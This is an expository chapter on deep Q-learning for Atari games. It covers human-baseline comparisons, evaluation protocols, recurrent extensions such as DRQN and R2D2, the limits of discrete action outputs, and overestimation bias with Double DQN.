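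The result about replay applies to DQN as DeepMind built it, since later designs such as PQN don't use a replay memory. *Squeezing More from the Stream* (Nilaksh, Clavaud and colleagues, 2026) describes "streaming" agents that learn Atari games from each transition once and then discard it. Earlier streaming agents stayed stable through normalisation inside the network and a specially designed optimiser, but they needed a lot of experience. Nilaksh's team made them learn faster by also training the network to predict its own future internal representations.

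The scores in the linear column are harder to interpret because a linear layer on pixels lacks more than convolution. It also has no hidden layers and cannot combine two pieces of information, such as the positions of the ball and the paddle. The low scores show that DQN needed more than a weighted sum of pixels, but not whether it needed a deep network.

### How close simpler features came

In *State of the Art Control of Atari Games Using Shallow Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Liang, Machado and colleagues suspected that much of DQN's success came from three assumptions built into its network: that an object matters in the same way wherever it appears, that a few recent frames are enough to show motion, and that small patches of pixels can identify objects. They added these assumptions to a linear learner one at a time.

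The initial feature set divides the screen into 16 × 14 tiles and records which colours each tile contains. The first improvement records pairs of colours and their relative position, wherever they occur on the screen. For example, one feature is on whenever a yellow pixel is three tiles below a red pixel. This gives about 6.9 million features, nearly all off at any moment. The agent still learns only one weight for each feature and action.

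With these features, the linear agent won its games of Pong by 20 to 15 on average, whereas earlier linear agents had lost almost every point. In Enduro it scored 241 with half as much training as the Contingency agent, which scored 159. It scored more than DeepMind's linear layer in Breakout, Enduro, Seaquest and Space Invaders, though the two teams trained and tested their agents differently. Its Breakout score was still poor, at 13.5 points.

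The second improvement compares colours on the current screen with colours five frames earlier to capture movement. The third groups neighbouring pixels into objects. The resulting feature set, Blob-PROST, came close to DQN in Machado and colleagues' later comparison. Liang and colleagues conclude that the general form of DQN's features may often matter more than the particular features it learns for a game.

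I think the evidence supports that for many Atari games, but DQN's learning is still important. People found the right assumptions for the linear agent partly by looking at what had worked in DQN, and they designed them for screens with 128 colours and blocky objects.

Liang and colleagues also object that DQN's 43 wins in the comparison by Mnih's team were over linear agents trained on far less data. The 2015 scores also come from one training run per game, so they don't show how much a second run would differ. A DQN rebuilt by Roderick and colleagues gives some idea. It averaged 339 in Breakout, 15% below the original, and 6,309 in Seaquest, 19% above it. They attribute the differences to the optimiser and the learning rate.

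### How human is "human-level"?

The 2015 article calls DQN's control "human-level" in its title and sets the threshold at 75% of the score of one professional human tester. The tester practised each game for about two hours and then played around 20 episodes of up to five minutes each. Neither the tester nor DQN had sound, and the tester could not pause or save the game.

DQN had about 38.6 days (926 hours) of play in each game, more than 460 times as much practice as the human player. But a person starts with years of other experience, so the comparison isn't simply unfair to the human. Kumaran and Hassabis point out that someone new to Breakout already knows how a ball bounces off a wall. The scores measure how well a trained network plays, and they are little evidence that DQN learns quickly.

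Two hours of practice is also not much for a human, and one person's scores are an unreliable standard. The human scores DeepMind reported changed between its 2013 and 2015 papers. In Pong, the human lost by three points in the first and won by nine in the second. In Space Invaders, the human score fell from 3,690 to 1,652, perhaps partly because the first figure is a median and the second is an average over episodes of at most five minutes. DQN's 2015 normalized score in Space Invaders is 121% using the later human score and 51% using the earlier one.

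The scores also don't show how long DQN could keep playing, because episodes ended after five minutes. In Enduro, a driving game, DQN scored 302 under this limit, close to the human tester's 310. In the tests of DQN's components, which had no such limit, the full system scored 1,006 after a fifth of the training.

In Beam Rider, a longer time limit favours the human. *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2015) contains a second set of human scores, which later papers use with a 30-minute limit. The human score for Beam Rider is 16,927 in this set, up from 5,775 in the first, while the score listed for DQN rises from 6,846 to 8,628, so DQN's result falls from 120% to 50%.

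Both sets are in circulation, and they differ in other games as well:

| Game | Human, 2015 article | Human, second set | DQN's 2015 score by the first | The same score by the second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing | 4.3 | 12.1 | 1,708% | 598% |
| Breakout | 31.8 | 30.5 | 1,327% | 1,387% |
| Assault | 1,496 | 742 | 246% | 604% |
| Asteroids | 13,157 | 47,389 | 7% | 2% |

On Assault, the second human score is half the first, which a difference in time limits can't explain. Percentages from different papers therefore can't be compared until the reader knows which human score each paper used.

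*Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (2019) used human world records as the baseline instead of the tester's scores, and argued that earlier claims of superhuman play might not be accurate. World records are a demanding standard because they come from people who devoted themselves to a single game, but each DQN was also trained on a single game.

### Starting from unfamiliar positions

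The no-op starts vary only the first few seconds of a game. *Massively Parallel Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2015), which presented a distributed version of DQN called Gorila, introduced a harder test called *human starts*. The agent started from each of 100 positions per game, taken from a human professional's play. Play ended at 30 minutes, including the human's part, and only points the agent earned counted.

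DQN did much worse in this test. Van Hasselt and colleagues reported that its median score fell from 93.5% to 47.5% and its average from 241% to 122%. The number of games in which it reached 75% of the human score fell from 29 to 19. DQN still scored 1,149% in Breakout, but it fell from 70% to just below random play in Asterix and from 54% to 4% in Zaxxon. In Video Pinball, DQN's best game under the original rules, the human scored less than random play, so the percentage is no longer meaningful.

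The longer time limit and harder starting positions may each explain part of the drop. But Gorila's results suggest that narrow experience was also a cause. Gorila used the same learning method with 100 copies of the agent playing at once. It beat DQN in 41 of 49 games from human starts, compared with 31 from no-op starts.

### Memorised games and sticky actions

Because the original emulator is deterministic, an agent can in principle score well by memorising a sequence of button presses. Machado and colleagues tested a program called the Brute that does this. It averaged 6,909 points in Asterix, nearly twice DQN's 3,501, but in Beam Rider it scored 1,132 to DQN's 4,687. In an earlier study with different rules, the Brute beat the best learning method of the time in 45 of 55 games.

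DQN can't have relied on one fixed sequence of actions in its tests. With ε = 0.05 and 15 decisions a second, it chose about 225 of the 4,500 actions in a five-minute episode at random, and it had to recover from the bad ones. The results from human starts suggest that it may still have learned to play well only in the situations its own habits led to.

Sticky actions address the problem by making the emulator repeat the agent's previous action at random, usually with a probability of 25%. The agent can't know when this will happen, so it has to respond to what is on the screen. The Brute fails under these conditions.

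Sticky actions have a milder effect on DQN. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* describes DQN as unhurt by them. *Dopamine* (2018), which presents a software framework for testing DQN and its descendants, found that they usually lower the scores of both DQN and Rainbow but leave Rainbow ahead. *Dopamine*'s account seems more accurate, since a player whose controls sometimes stick is likely to lose some points.

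Researchers still test agents under different rules, so the scores in two 2026 papers can't be compared directly with DQN's. *Optimistic Policy Regularization* uses sticky actions at 25%, but its agents hold each action for 16 frames instead of four because two frame-skipping settings multiply. *AtariBench*, which tests vision-language models (networks that take in both images and text) on 20 games, switches sticky actions off and pauses the game while the model chooses its next moves.

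### Atari scores since DQN

DQN's lead didn't last long. *Rainbow* (2017) combined six improvements to DQN that other researchers had developed separately, and it set a new record for the Atari games as a whole. From no-op starts, *Rainbow* lists these scores:

| Game | DQN | Rainbow |
|---|---|---|
| Alien | 1,620 | 9,492 |
| Amidar | 978 | 5,131 |
| Assault | 4,280 | 14,199 |
| Asterix | 4,359 | 428,200 |
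| Berzerk | 586 | 2,546 |

By the second set of human scores, Alien went from 20% to 134% and Asterix from 50% to more than 5,000%.

A better agent can score lower than an older one in the same game if it is tested under stricter rules. *Interpretable experiential learning based on state history and global feedback* (2026) collects Breakout scores from several papers. Rainbow-IQN, an extension of Rainbow, averaged 175 after 200 million frames, less than half of DQN's 401. The 2019 study that introduced Rainbow-IQN used sticky actions and gave the agent all 18 actions in every game, although only four do anything useful in Breakout. These stricter rules probably account for much of the gap. R2D2, a recurrent descendant of DQN that learns each game from many copies played in parallel, reached 837 to 864, and Agent57, which added better exploration, scored 790.

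DQN's design is still in use in 2026. *On BatchNorm Forward Modes in Value-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) runs its experiments with the same three convolutional layers, 512 units, million-transition memory and target-network interval as the 2015 system. The main difference is that the network outputs a probability distribution over returns for each action instead of a single value. *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (2026) includes Rainbow and IQN, another DQN descendant, among its baselines on ten difficult games. Which of the two ranks higher depends on whether the score covers all of training or only the last tenth.

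Many researchers now study how little experience an agent needs. In the Atari 100K setting, an agent gets 100,000 decisions per game, which at four frames each is a little under two hours of play, about as much as DeepMind's human tester had. Lu, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong*, retrained five recent agents under this limit. Unlike DQN, all five learn a model of the game and practise inside it. In Pong, four of them averaged between 17.7 and 20.8 points, and the fifth, DreamerV3, averaged −5.5. DQN scored 18.9 with 500 times as many decisions as these agents had, and the human tester scored 9.3.

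Those four agents beat the tester after a similar amount of practice, at least in a simple game and with one training run each. Other games remain hard with so little practice. Lu and colleagues report that some runs in Freeway never scored a point, although DQN slightly outscored the human in that game in 2015. In Private Eye, one of DQN's worst games, some runs collected the small reward in the opening scene and got no further.

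## Adding memory to DQN

DQN chooses each action using only the last four frames. Hausknecht and Stone (2015), in *Deep Recurrent Q-Learning for Partially Observable MDPs*, replaced the four frames with a single frame and a layer that carries information from one decision to the next. They changed as little else as possible so that a comparison with DQN would show what memory adds.

### What a stack of frames leaves out

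Suppose the ball in Pong is level with the paddle and moving towards it. The paddle has to go up if the ball is rising and down if it is falling, but a single frame looks the same in both cases. Say that "up" is worth 0.9 when the ball is rising and −0.9 when it is falling, and that both cases are equally common. A network that receives one frame must give "up" the same value in both, and the value with the smallest squared error is the average, 0. By the same reasoning, "down" also comes out at 0, so the network's values don't favor either move. More training doesn't help, because a single frame doesn't show whether the ball is rising or falling.

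A second frame solves this problem, since the difference between the two positions gives the ball's direction and speed. It does the same for the drifting icebergs in Frostbite and the ball in Double Dunk, a basketball game. DQN's stack of four frames is enough for all of these, but it covers just a fifth of a second. A longer stack would cover more time but would still have a limit, and at 15 decisions a second, a minute of history would take a stack of 900 frames.

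### One frame and an LSTM

DRQN receives one 84 × 84 picture per decision and passes it through the same three convolutional layers as DQN. It replaces DQN's first fully connected layer with a *long short-term memory* (LSTM) layer of 512 units. A linear layer then turns the LSTM's output into one value per action.

The LSTM keeps two lists of 512 numbers, the cell contents c and the output h, which together make up its *hidden state*. At each step t it updates them as follows, multiplying the lists element by element:

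c(t) = f × c(t−1) + i × g

h(t) = o × tanh(c(t))

Here g is the candidate new content. The *gates* f, i and o are numbers between 0 and 1 that set how much old content stays, how much new content enters and how much of the result reaches the next layer. The layer computes g and the gates from the features of the current picture and the previous output h(t−1). If f is 0.9 at every step, about 35% of a stored number remains after ten steps, and if f is 0.99, about 90% remains. Training adjusts the weights used to compute the gates, so the network can learn what to keep and for how long.

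In principle, an LSTM can find the ball's velocity by storing its position at one step and comparing it with the position at the next. Using a version of Pong in which half the screens were blank, Hausknecht and Stone looked for the screens that most strongly activated individual LSTM units. One unit responded when the agent missed the ball, another when the ball bounced off a paddle, and a third when it bounced off a wall. All three events involve movement, which a single frame doesn't show.

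The LSTM also makes the network much bigger. The three gates and the new content each need their own weights for 3,136 features and 512 previous outputs, which gives

4 × 512 × (3,136 + 512 + 1) ≈ 7.5 million parameters

DRQN's LSTM has more parameters than the fully connected layer it replaces, which has 1.6 million, so a difference in score between DQN and DRQN could come from the extra parameters as well as from the memory.

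Hausknecht and Stone chose this design after trying several on Beam Rider. Replacing the fully connected layer with the LSTM worked better than placing the LSTM on top of it, perhaps because replacing it gave the LSTM direct access to the convolutional features. They also tried combining the LSTM with a stack of four frames, so that the convolutional layers could detect velocity and the LSTM could be used for other things. This version took the longest to train and didn't raise the scores.

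### Replaying sequences

DQN can train on isolated transitions because each one includes the whole input. DRQN's estimate also depends on its hidden state, so it has to train on sequences. It uses *backpropagation through time*, which runs a copy of the network at each consecutive step, treats the copies as one deep network with shared weights, and sends the errors back through all of them. Hausknecht and Stone used ten steps, about two-thirds of a second of play.

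They tried two ways of drawing these sequences from the replay memory. *Sequential updates* go through a randomly chosen episode from beginning to end, carrying the hidden state forward. This gives the LSTM as long a history as it has in real play, but consecutive updates come from the same episode, which replay in DQN was mainly meant to avoid. *Random updates* start at a random point in a random episode and train on ten steps. This keeps the training data varied, but the hidden state has to start at zero each time.

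Zeroing the hidden state makes long memories hard to learn. In a game where picking up a key makes a door worth a point 20 decisions later, no ten-step sequence contains both the key and the door. The zeroed state carries nothing over from before the sequence, so the network isn't trained to remember the key. At the start of a sequence, the network lacks even short-term memory. On the first step in Pong, it has to estimate values without the ball's velocity, and the unavoidable errors still change the weights. During actual play, the hidden state builds up over a whole episode, so it may take values that never occurred in training.

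Hausknecht and Stone cite evidence that an LSTM trained on short sequences can generalize to longer ones. In their own tests, both kinds of update gave similar scores, so they used random updates for all their reported results. The similar scores are weak evidence that zeroing the LSTM's hidden state does little harm, because the scores would also be similar if the games needed little memory.

### Ordinary and flickering games

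Hausknecht and Stone compared the networks on nine ordinary games, training each network for 10 million iterations with a replay memory of 400,000 transitions. The DQN they built for the comparison scored higher than DeepMind's in five of the nine games but less than half as much in Centipede and Chopper Command.

Hausknecht and Stone did not expect memory to help on the 49 games that Mnih's team had used, because they could not identify any that was still partially observable given four frames. Blackjack, where the dealer's cards are hidden, would have qualified, but the emulator did not support it.

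*Flickering* versions of the games, in which each screen is blank with probability 0.5, create a need for memory. For flickering Pong, DQN received a stack of ten frames, to match the ten steps over which DRQN trains. The longer stack matters because an agent needs at least two visible screens to work out a velocity. The chance of having fewer than two is (1 + 4)/16, or 31%, with four screens and (1 + 10)/1,024, or 1.1%, with ten.

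| Game | DQN | DRQN | DQN, flickering | DRQN, flickering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroids | 1,070 | 1,020 | 1,010 | 1,032 |
| Beam Rider | 6,923 | 3,269 | 1,686 | 618 |
| Bowling | 72 | 62 | 57 | 66 |
| Centipede | 3,653 | 3,534 | 5,268 | 4,319 |
| Chopper Command | 1,460 | 2,070 | 1,450 | 1,330 |
| Double Dunk | −10 | −2 | −16.2 | −14 |
| Frostbite | 519 | 2,875 | 436 | 414 |
| Ice Hockey | −3.5 | −4.4 | −4.2 | −5.4 |
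| Ms. Pac-Man | 2,363 | 2,048 | 1,824 | 1,739 |
| Pong | – | – | −9.9 | 12.1 |

On the ordinary games, DRQN scored higher than DQN in three and lower in six. Only two of the differences were statistically significant: DRQN scored more than five times as much as DQN in Frostbite and less than half as much in Beam Rider, the game used to choose DRQN's design.

In Frostbite, the player jumps across rows of moving icebergs to collect ice for an igloo, then enters it to reach the next level. DRQN's score rose sharply after about 12,000 episodes, when the agent learned to get past the first level reliably. A lucky discovery in one training run is unlikely to explain the rise, because a separate team that rebuilt DRQN two years later scored 2,412 in Frostbite. The same team scored −12.8 in Double Dunk, no better than DQN, so DRQN's original score of −2 there was probably noise.

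With flickering screens, DRQN beat DQN in four games and lost in six, and again only two differences were significant. DRQN went from losing to winning in Pong, but it scored barely a third as much as DQN in Beam Rider, and its advantage in Frostbite disappeared.

The flickering versions are a poor test of memory in several of these games. Blanking half the screens hardly changed the scores in Asteroids, and both agents did better in flickering Centipede than in the ordinary game, although losing screens should hurt an agent that relies on what it sees. Both agents played Asteroids only a little better than at random, so they had little skill to lose. Pong is a better test because the agents play the ordinary game well and need to know where the ball is going. Hausknecht and Stone call Pong an outlier and conclude that recurrence has no systematic benefit over stacking frames.

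### Changing the screens after training

Hausknecht and Stone also trained agents on one kind of screen and tested them on another. A DRQN trained on flickering Pong played steadily better as they showed it more of the screens in testing, and almost perfectly when they showed it all of them, so it had not come to depend on the blanks.

"Deep Recurrent Q-Learning for Partially Observable MDPs" also tested the best networks from the nine ordinary games on flickering screens. Both agents lost a large part of their scores, but DRQN kept a larger share than DQN at every level of flickering. This is the most consistent result in DRQN's favour, and it makes sense because a blank frame takes up a quarter of DQN's four-frame stack, whereas the LSTM can keep what it stored earlier. A DQN with a longer stack might have lost less.

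### The cost in computing time

Hausknecht and Stone timed 1,000 passes through each network on one graphics card. The backward pass, which computes the weight changes, took 13.6 milliseconds for DQN with four frames and 77.3 milliseconds, almost six times as long, for DRQN with one frame and ten steps. Over 10 million iterations, the backward passes alone would take 1.6 days for DQN and 8.9 days for DRQN. A DQN with ten frames took 26.7 milliseconds, so stacking was also the faster way to train with ten frames of history. During play, DRQN is slightly faster because it processes one frame per decision instead of four.

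Longer sequences are much more expensive. Training on 30 steps with ten stacked frames would take over 56 days.

### How much memory Atari games need

Hausknecht and Stone's judgement about the 49 games is plausible for most of them, but they reached it by looking for hidden information and not finding any. Castro (2025) argues in *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* that researchers should treat the Arcade Learning Environment as partially observable. He trained DQN on five games with different amounts of frame stacking and frame skipping, and the scores varied greatly. He concludes that the frames are observations rather than states, and that stacking is one way to handle this.

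That doesn't contradict Hausknecht and Stone, who agree that one frame is not enough. Castro's experiment also can't show that four frames are too few, since changing the stack changes both what the network has to learn and the information available to it. But he also points out that clipping hides part of the reward, which extra frames can't recover.

The nine-game comparison therefore shows that an LSTM can replace a short stack of frames. It provides little evidence about whether an LSTM can remember something for a minute, because the games didn't clearly require it and the ten-step updates gave the network little chance to learn it.

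### Feeding in past actions

DRQN receives the screens but not the agent's own moves. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2017), in *On Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning for POMDPs*, argue that this discards something essential. An agent that knew the rules of a partially observable environment would keep a *belief*, a probability b(s) for each state, and update it after each action a and observation z:

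b′(s′) ∝ p(z | s′, a) × Σ p(s′ | s, a) b(s)

The sum runs over all states s, and ∝ means the results must still be scaled to add up to 1. The action appears in both factors. In flickering Pong, for example, an agent that pressed "up" while the screen was blank can work out roughly where its paddle is now only if it remembers doing so.

One objection is that the actions are redundant, because anyone who knows an agent's fixed rule and all its observations can reconstruct its moves. Zhu's team accepts this but replies that training cuts the history down to ten steps, too few to reconstruct the moves. Epsilon-greedy play is a further reason to include the actions, since some are chosen at random and can't be predicted from the history of screens.

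Their action-specific deep recurrent Q-network (ADRQN) pairs each screen with the action that preceded it. At first they attached the action to the image features as a list of 18 numbers, with a 1 for the action taken and 0 for the rest. This worked badly, which they attributed to the imbalance between 18 numbers and 3,136 features. So they added a small fully connected layer that expands the action to 512 numbers before it reaches the LSTM. ADRQN otherwise trains like DRQN, on random ten-step sequences starting from a zeroed hidden state.

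On five ordinary games, ADRQN scored about the same as DRQN. On the flickering versions it did better in all five:

| Flickering game | DRQN, Hausknecht and Stone | DRQN, Zhu and colleagues | ADRQN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 12.1 | 1.6 | 7.0 |
| Frostbite | 414 | 674 | 2,003 |
| Chopper Command | 1,330 | 1,090 | 1,608 |
| Asteroids | 1,032 | 871 | 1,040 |
| Double Dunk | −14 | −14.4 | −13 |

The evidence for ADRQN is convincing in Frostbite, where it scored almost as much with half the screens missing as it did when it saw every screen (2,291), while the scores of both versions of DRQN collapsed. The evidence is weaker in Asteroids, where ADRQN scored only 8 points more than the original DRQN, and in Pong, where it beat the DRQN that Zhu's team trained but scored well below the original.

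*Investigating Action Encodings in Recurrent Neural Networks in Reinforcement Learning* (Schlegel, Tkachuk and colleagues, 2026) compares attaching the action to the input, which is an *additive* update, with a *multiplicative* update, in which each action has its own set of weights for transforming the memory. On a ring of six positions, for instance, the action "clockwise" has to turn a memory of position 2 into position 3, and a memory of position 3 into position 4. An action that adds a fixed amount to the memory does this less naturally. The multiplicative update is also less sensitive to the length of the training sequences, but it needs many more parameters. For an Atari-sized layer with 18 actions, 1,024 inputs and 1,024 memory units, Schlegel and colleagues put the number at 38 million, compared with 2 million for the additive update.

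### R2D2: stored states and burn-in

Four years after DRQN, DeepMind's *Recurrent Experience Replay in Distributed Reinforcement Learning*, by Kapturowski, Ostrovski and colleagues, dealt with the zeroed hidden state. Its agent, R2D2 (Recurrent Replay Distributed DQN), saves the LSTM's hidden state along with each stretch of experience while playing. When it later trains on that stretch, it starts from the saved state instead of from zero.

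The saved state can also be *stale*, because an older version of the network produced it and its 512 numbers may represent something different in the current one. R2D2 therefore adds a *burn-in*. It runs the current network over 40 steps without training on them, which brings the hidden state up to date, and then trains on the next 80. At 15 decisions a second, the burn-in covers 2.7 seconds of play and the training covers 5.3. Schlegel's team instead treats the saved state as learnable and adjusts it in the replay memory along with the network's weights.

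R2D2 quadrupled the previous best result on the set of 57 Atari games. Memory doesn't explain all of the improvement, because R2D2 also collects experience from many copies of the game at once and replays the most informative parts more often. Still, its success suggests that memory can help on Atari, and it made recurrent Q-learning a standard choice for groups with enough computing power.

### Memory in recent agents

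The main expense in R2D2 is the convolutional network, which has to process every picture in every sequence. Clark, Evers and Hare (2025), in *Recurrent Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Have to be Slow*, count the passes. R2D2 trains on 64 sequences of 120 steps, and both the main and the target network have to process them:

64 × (40 + 80) × 2 = 15,360 passes

RISE needs 512 passes for a batch of 256 decisions, even though each decision comes with a history of 160 steps, because it splits the network in two. A trainable convolutional network processes only the current input. A second image network, trained beforehand on photographs and then frozen, turns each screen into 512 numbers that feed the LSTM. Since the frozen network never changes, RISE can compute these numbers once and keep them in the replay memory.

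R2D2 needs three passes per updated value and RISE needs two. This gap is smaller than the gap in total passes because R2D2 updates 5,120 values per batch and RISE updates 256. RISE's main advantage is that its 256 decisions can come from 256 unrelated moments, whereas R2D2 trains on 80 consecutive ones at a time.

Clark and colleagues added RISE to Beyond The Rainbow, a strong descendant of DQN that has no memory. Its human-normalised score on 55 Atari games, averaged over the middle half of the results, rose by 35.6%. Much of the gain seems to come from memory rather than the frozen image network, because feeding the LSTM shrunken screens instead also helped, though less. Some games improved a lot and others not at all. Neither RISE nor an ordinary LSTM raised the score of Rainbow, a weaker agent. Clark and colleagues suspect that memory helps only agents that are already fairly good, which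 would also fit DRQN's mixed results.

Memory can also do harm. Wang, He and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Memory in Model-Free RL with POPGym Arcade*, built ten Atari-like games in two versions, one that shows everything and one that hides part of the state. In their Minesweeper, for example, the harder version reveals only the current cell, so the player has to remember all the others. This allows two separate measurements:

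memory bias = score with memory − score without memory, both on the full version

observability gap = score on the full version − score on the partial version, both with memory

The bias was negative for all seven kinds of memory, meaning agents with memory did worse than agents without it when there was nothing to remember, even though each network had a connection that bypassed its memory. Two kinds of memory scored nearly the same on the partially observable versions (0.469 and 0.471), but one was better at reconstructing the hidden state and had a larger bias. Atari scores like DRQN's mix these two effects, and DRQN's loss to DQN in Beam Rider may be due to the bias.

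Wang and colleagues traced part of the problem to what the networks keep in memory. On the full versions, only the current screen matters for future reward, but screens from the first two-thirds of an episode still had a significant effect on the estimated action values. A single corrupted frame could therefore stay in memory and change the agent's choices long afterwards. This seems at odds with DRQN's tolerance of blank screens, but the results probably differ because a corrupted screen adds false information to the memory and a blank one adds none.

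Two of the same researchers then asked whether an agent needs to train its memory at all. Wang, He and Jin (2026), in *Does Learning Recurrent Networks Matter in Partially Observable RL?*, gave Q-learning agents recurrent layers with random weights and never updated them, training only the layers around them. They tested two types of layer, the gated recurrent unit (GRU), a simpler relative of the LSTM, and the linear recurrent unit (LRU):

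| Average score | Trained LRU | Frozen LRU | Trained GRU | Frozen GRU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 tasks without images | 0.458 | 0.464 | 0.435 | 0.386 |
| 4 tasks with images | 0.624 | 0.694 | 0.676 | 0.643 |

The frozen LRU matched the trained one on tasks without images and did better on tasks with images, while the frozen GRU did slightly worse than its trained version on both. A random recurrent layer mixes each new input into what it already holds, so traces of past inputs persist without any training, and later layers can learn to use them. In a separate test with a different learning method, a frozen LRU still recalled a single bit perfectly after 256 steps, while a trained one did so after 512. However, Wang and colleagues mention earlier work in which agents with frozen recurrent layers failed at tasks that required exact counting.

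RISE freezes the image network and trains the memory, while the frozen-memory agents do the opposite. These results suggest that freezing both would keep hidden states saved in the replay memory from going stale. The agent could then train on single decisions with as little computation as DQN.

### What memory leaves unchanged

Adding an LSTM gives the network better information for estimating action values but doesn't change how the agent uses them. DRQN and ADRQN still end in a linear layer with one output per action, and the agent still picks the action with the largest value. Around the same time as DRQN, another group combined an LSTM with Q-learning for text adventures. One of these games had 222 possible actions, compared with Atari's 18, but they were still a fixed list.

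ADRQN also keeps DQN's epsilon schedule for exploration. Its random moves ignore everything in memory, so the agent can still step into a pit it remembers falling into. Agent57, which builds on R2D2, needed a separate exploration method in addition to memory.

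## The limits of one output per action

The recurrent networks kept DQN's last layer, which has one output for each action. Mnih and colleagues chose this layout to save computation, since a network that takes the action as an input has to run once per action.

Based on its layer sizes, one pass through the 2015 network takes about 9.35 million multiplications, so 18 passes, one per action, would take 168 million. With separate outputs, each extra action adds only 512 multiplications to a single pass. Running the convolutional layers once and feeding the action in after them would reduce the total for 18 actions to about 37 million, still four times as many as DQN uses.

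DQN has a separate output for each of the 18 joystick actions, so it also needs no assumption about how parts of an action combine. It can give "left and fire" a high value even when "left" and "fire" are both poor moves on their own, as when the player must turn and shoot at once.

### A list fixed in advance

DQN takes a maximum over its outputs, so it needs a finite list of actions. But a steering wheel or a motor has a continuous range of settings. Lillicrap, Hunt and colleagues (2015), in *Continuous Control with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, point out that finding the best setting would require a separate optimisation at every step, which is too slow with a large network. Their method trains a second network to output the action.

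The simplest way to keep DQN's output layer is discretisation, which replaces the range with a few settings. But with N settings for each of n joints, the list has Nⁿ actions. Lillicrap and colleagues give the example of a human arm, which has seven degrees of freedom. Even with only three settings for each (push one way, push the other way or do nothing), there are 3⁷ = 2,187 actions. Finer control makes the list much longer:

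| Settings per joint | Actions for seven joints | Parameters in DQN's output layer |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2,187 | 1.1 million |
| 5 | 78,125 | 40 million |
| 10 | 10 million | 5.1 billion |

With 2,187 actions, the longer output layer would add only about 12% to the computation in each pass, so computation isn't yet the obstacle. Lillicrap and colleagues worry more about exploring so many actions, and judge that training a DQN on them is "likely intractable".

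Giving each joint its own group of outputs would reduce 2,187 outputs to 7 × 3 = 21. But *An Advantage-based Optimization Method for Reinforcement Learning in Large Action Space* (Lin, Huang and Chen, 2024) notes that choosing the best setting for each joint separately doesn't always give the best combination. The full list of 2,187 outputs handles this case well.

### Every action needs its own data

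Suppose a car's steering has 19 settings, from −45° to 45° in steps of 5°. Shuffling which output stands for which angle before training would not affect how well DQN learns, because neither the network nor the loss uses their order. After trying 10°, the agent therefore has no more basis for predicting a similar result from 15° than from −40°. Lillicrap and colleagues note more generally that discretisation throws away information about the structure of the actions.

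The network can still learn that 10° and 15° have similar values, but only from data on both. If the agent used all its actions equally often, a batch of 32 transitions would contain, on average, 1.8 examples of each action if there were 18 actions. With 2,187 actions, each output would get one example about every 68 batches.

*Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning* says that an ordinary Q-network updates the value of one action and leaves the others untouched. This is true of a table and of the weights in the last layer. But all actions share the lower layers, as the worked update for "right" showed, so some of what the network learns about one action carries over to others, though not especially to similar ones.

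The same paper measured how redundant actions affect learning in a maze of three connected corridors, where the exact action values are known. The agent could move in four directions or stay still, and the experimenters added more actions that did nothing. They trained networks to estimate the action values of a fixed policy. With 5 actions, an ordinary network learned about as fast as one that also estimates a value shared by all actions. With 10 actions it learned more slowly than the other network, and with 20 the gap was wider. The ordinary network had to learn the value of each added action separately, even though they all do the same thing.

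### Greedy play is deterministic

An agent that always takes the action with the highest value makes the same choice whenever it sees the same input. This is sufficient in a fully observed Markov decision process, where some deterministic policy is always as good as any random one. In rock-paper-scissors, however, an opponent who notices that the agent always plays paper can win every round. The safe policy is to choose among the three moves at random with equal probability, which an agent that always takes the highest-valued action can't do.

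Random choices can also help when the agent can't see the whole state. Suppose two rooms look identical, one to the left of a goal and one to the right. An agent that always goes right reaches the goal from the left room but pushes against a wall forever in the other. If it instead chose its direction by coin flip, it would leave either room in two steps on average. Epsilon-greedy play with ε = 0.05 would take 40 steps on average to leave the right room, because the agent would go left only 2.5% of the time. Memory would work better, since the agent could notice that going right had failed.

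Determinism comes from the rule for choosing actions, so a different rule could use the same outputs to choose at random. Determinism matters little in most Atari games, where the opponents follow fixed programs that don't adapt to the player's habits.

### Why the highest estimate is too high

Taking a maximum also distorts the values themselves. Suppose m actions are equally good and their estimates have independent errors spread evenly between −e and e. On average, m random points divide this range into m + 1 equal gaps, and the highest point lies one gap below the top. The average error of the highest estimate is therefore

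e − 2e/(m + 1) = e(m − 1)/(m + 1)

This bias can't exceed e, because no single error does. Normally distributed errors have no upper limit, so the bias keeps growing as the list gets longer, though slowly:

| Actions | Errors spread evenly between −e and e | Normal errors with standard deviation σ |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.33e | 0.56σ |
| 4 | 0.60e | 1.03σ |
| 18 | 0.89e | 1.82σ |
| 2,187 | 0.999e | about 3.5σ |

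The highest estimate can be too high even when the errors are not independent or random. Van Hasselt and colleagues proved that if m actions are equally good and their errors add up to zero but have an average square of C > 0, the highest estimate is too high by at least √(C/(m − 1)). With four actions and C = 1, that is about 0.58. The bound gets smaller as m grows, but this doesn't mean that longer lists of actions are safer, because the error is that small only in the unlikely case where one estimate is far too low and all the others are too high by the same amount.

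In Q-learning the bias also accumulates, because each inflated value becomes part of the target for the state before it. If every state adds a bias β and all values are already too high by B, the new targets are too high by γ(B + β). This settles at

B = γβ/(1 − γ)

or 99β with DQN's discount factor of 0.99. With 18 equally good actions and errors of at most 0.05, β is 0.045 and the values end up about 4.4 too high.

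If all values were too high by the same amount, the agent would still choose the same actions, so the harm comes from uneven errors. When one action is better than all the others by more than 2e, errors of at most e can't change which estimate is highest, and the bias disappears. Overestimation is largest in states where the choice of action hardly matters, which can make them look better than states where one action is clearly right.

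In Atari games, the two best actions often have nearly equal values. *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning* reports that after training with Double DQN on Seaquest, the average gap between the values of the best and second-best actions was about 0.04, while the average value of a state was about 15.

### Double DQN

Double DQN reduces the bias by using one network to choose the next action and another to value it:

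target = r + γ Q(s′, a\*; θ⁻), where a\* is the action with the highest Q(s′, a; θ)

Suppose two actions are both worth 5. The network in training estimates them at 5.4 and 4.8, and the target network estimates them at 4.9 and 5.3. DQN would use the target network's highest estimate, 5.3. Double DQN chooses the first action because the network in training gives it the higher estimate, but uses the target network's estimate for that action, 4.9. If the two networks' errors were independent, this estimate would be right on average.

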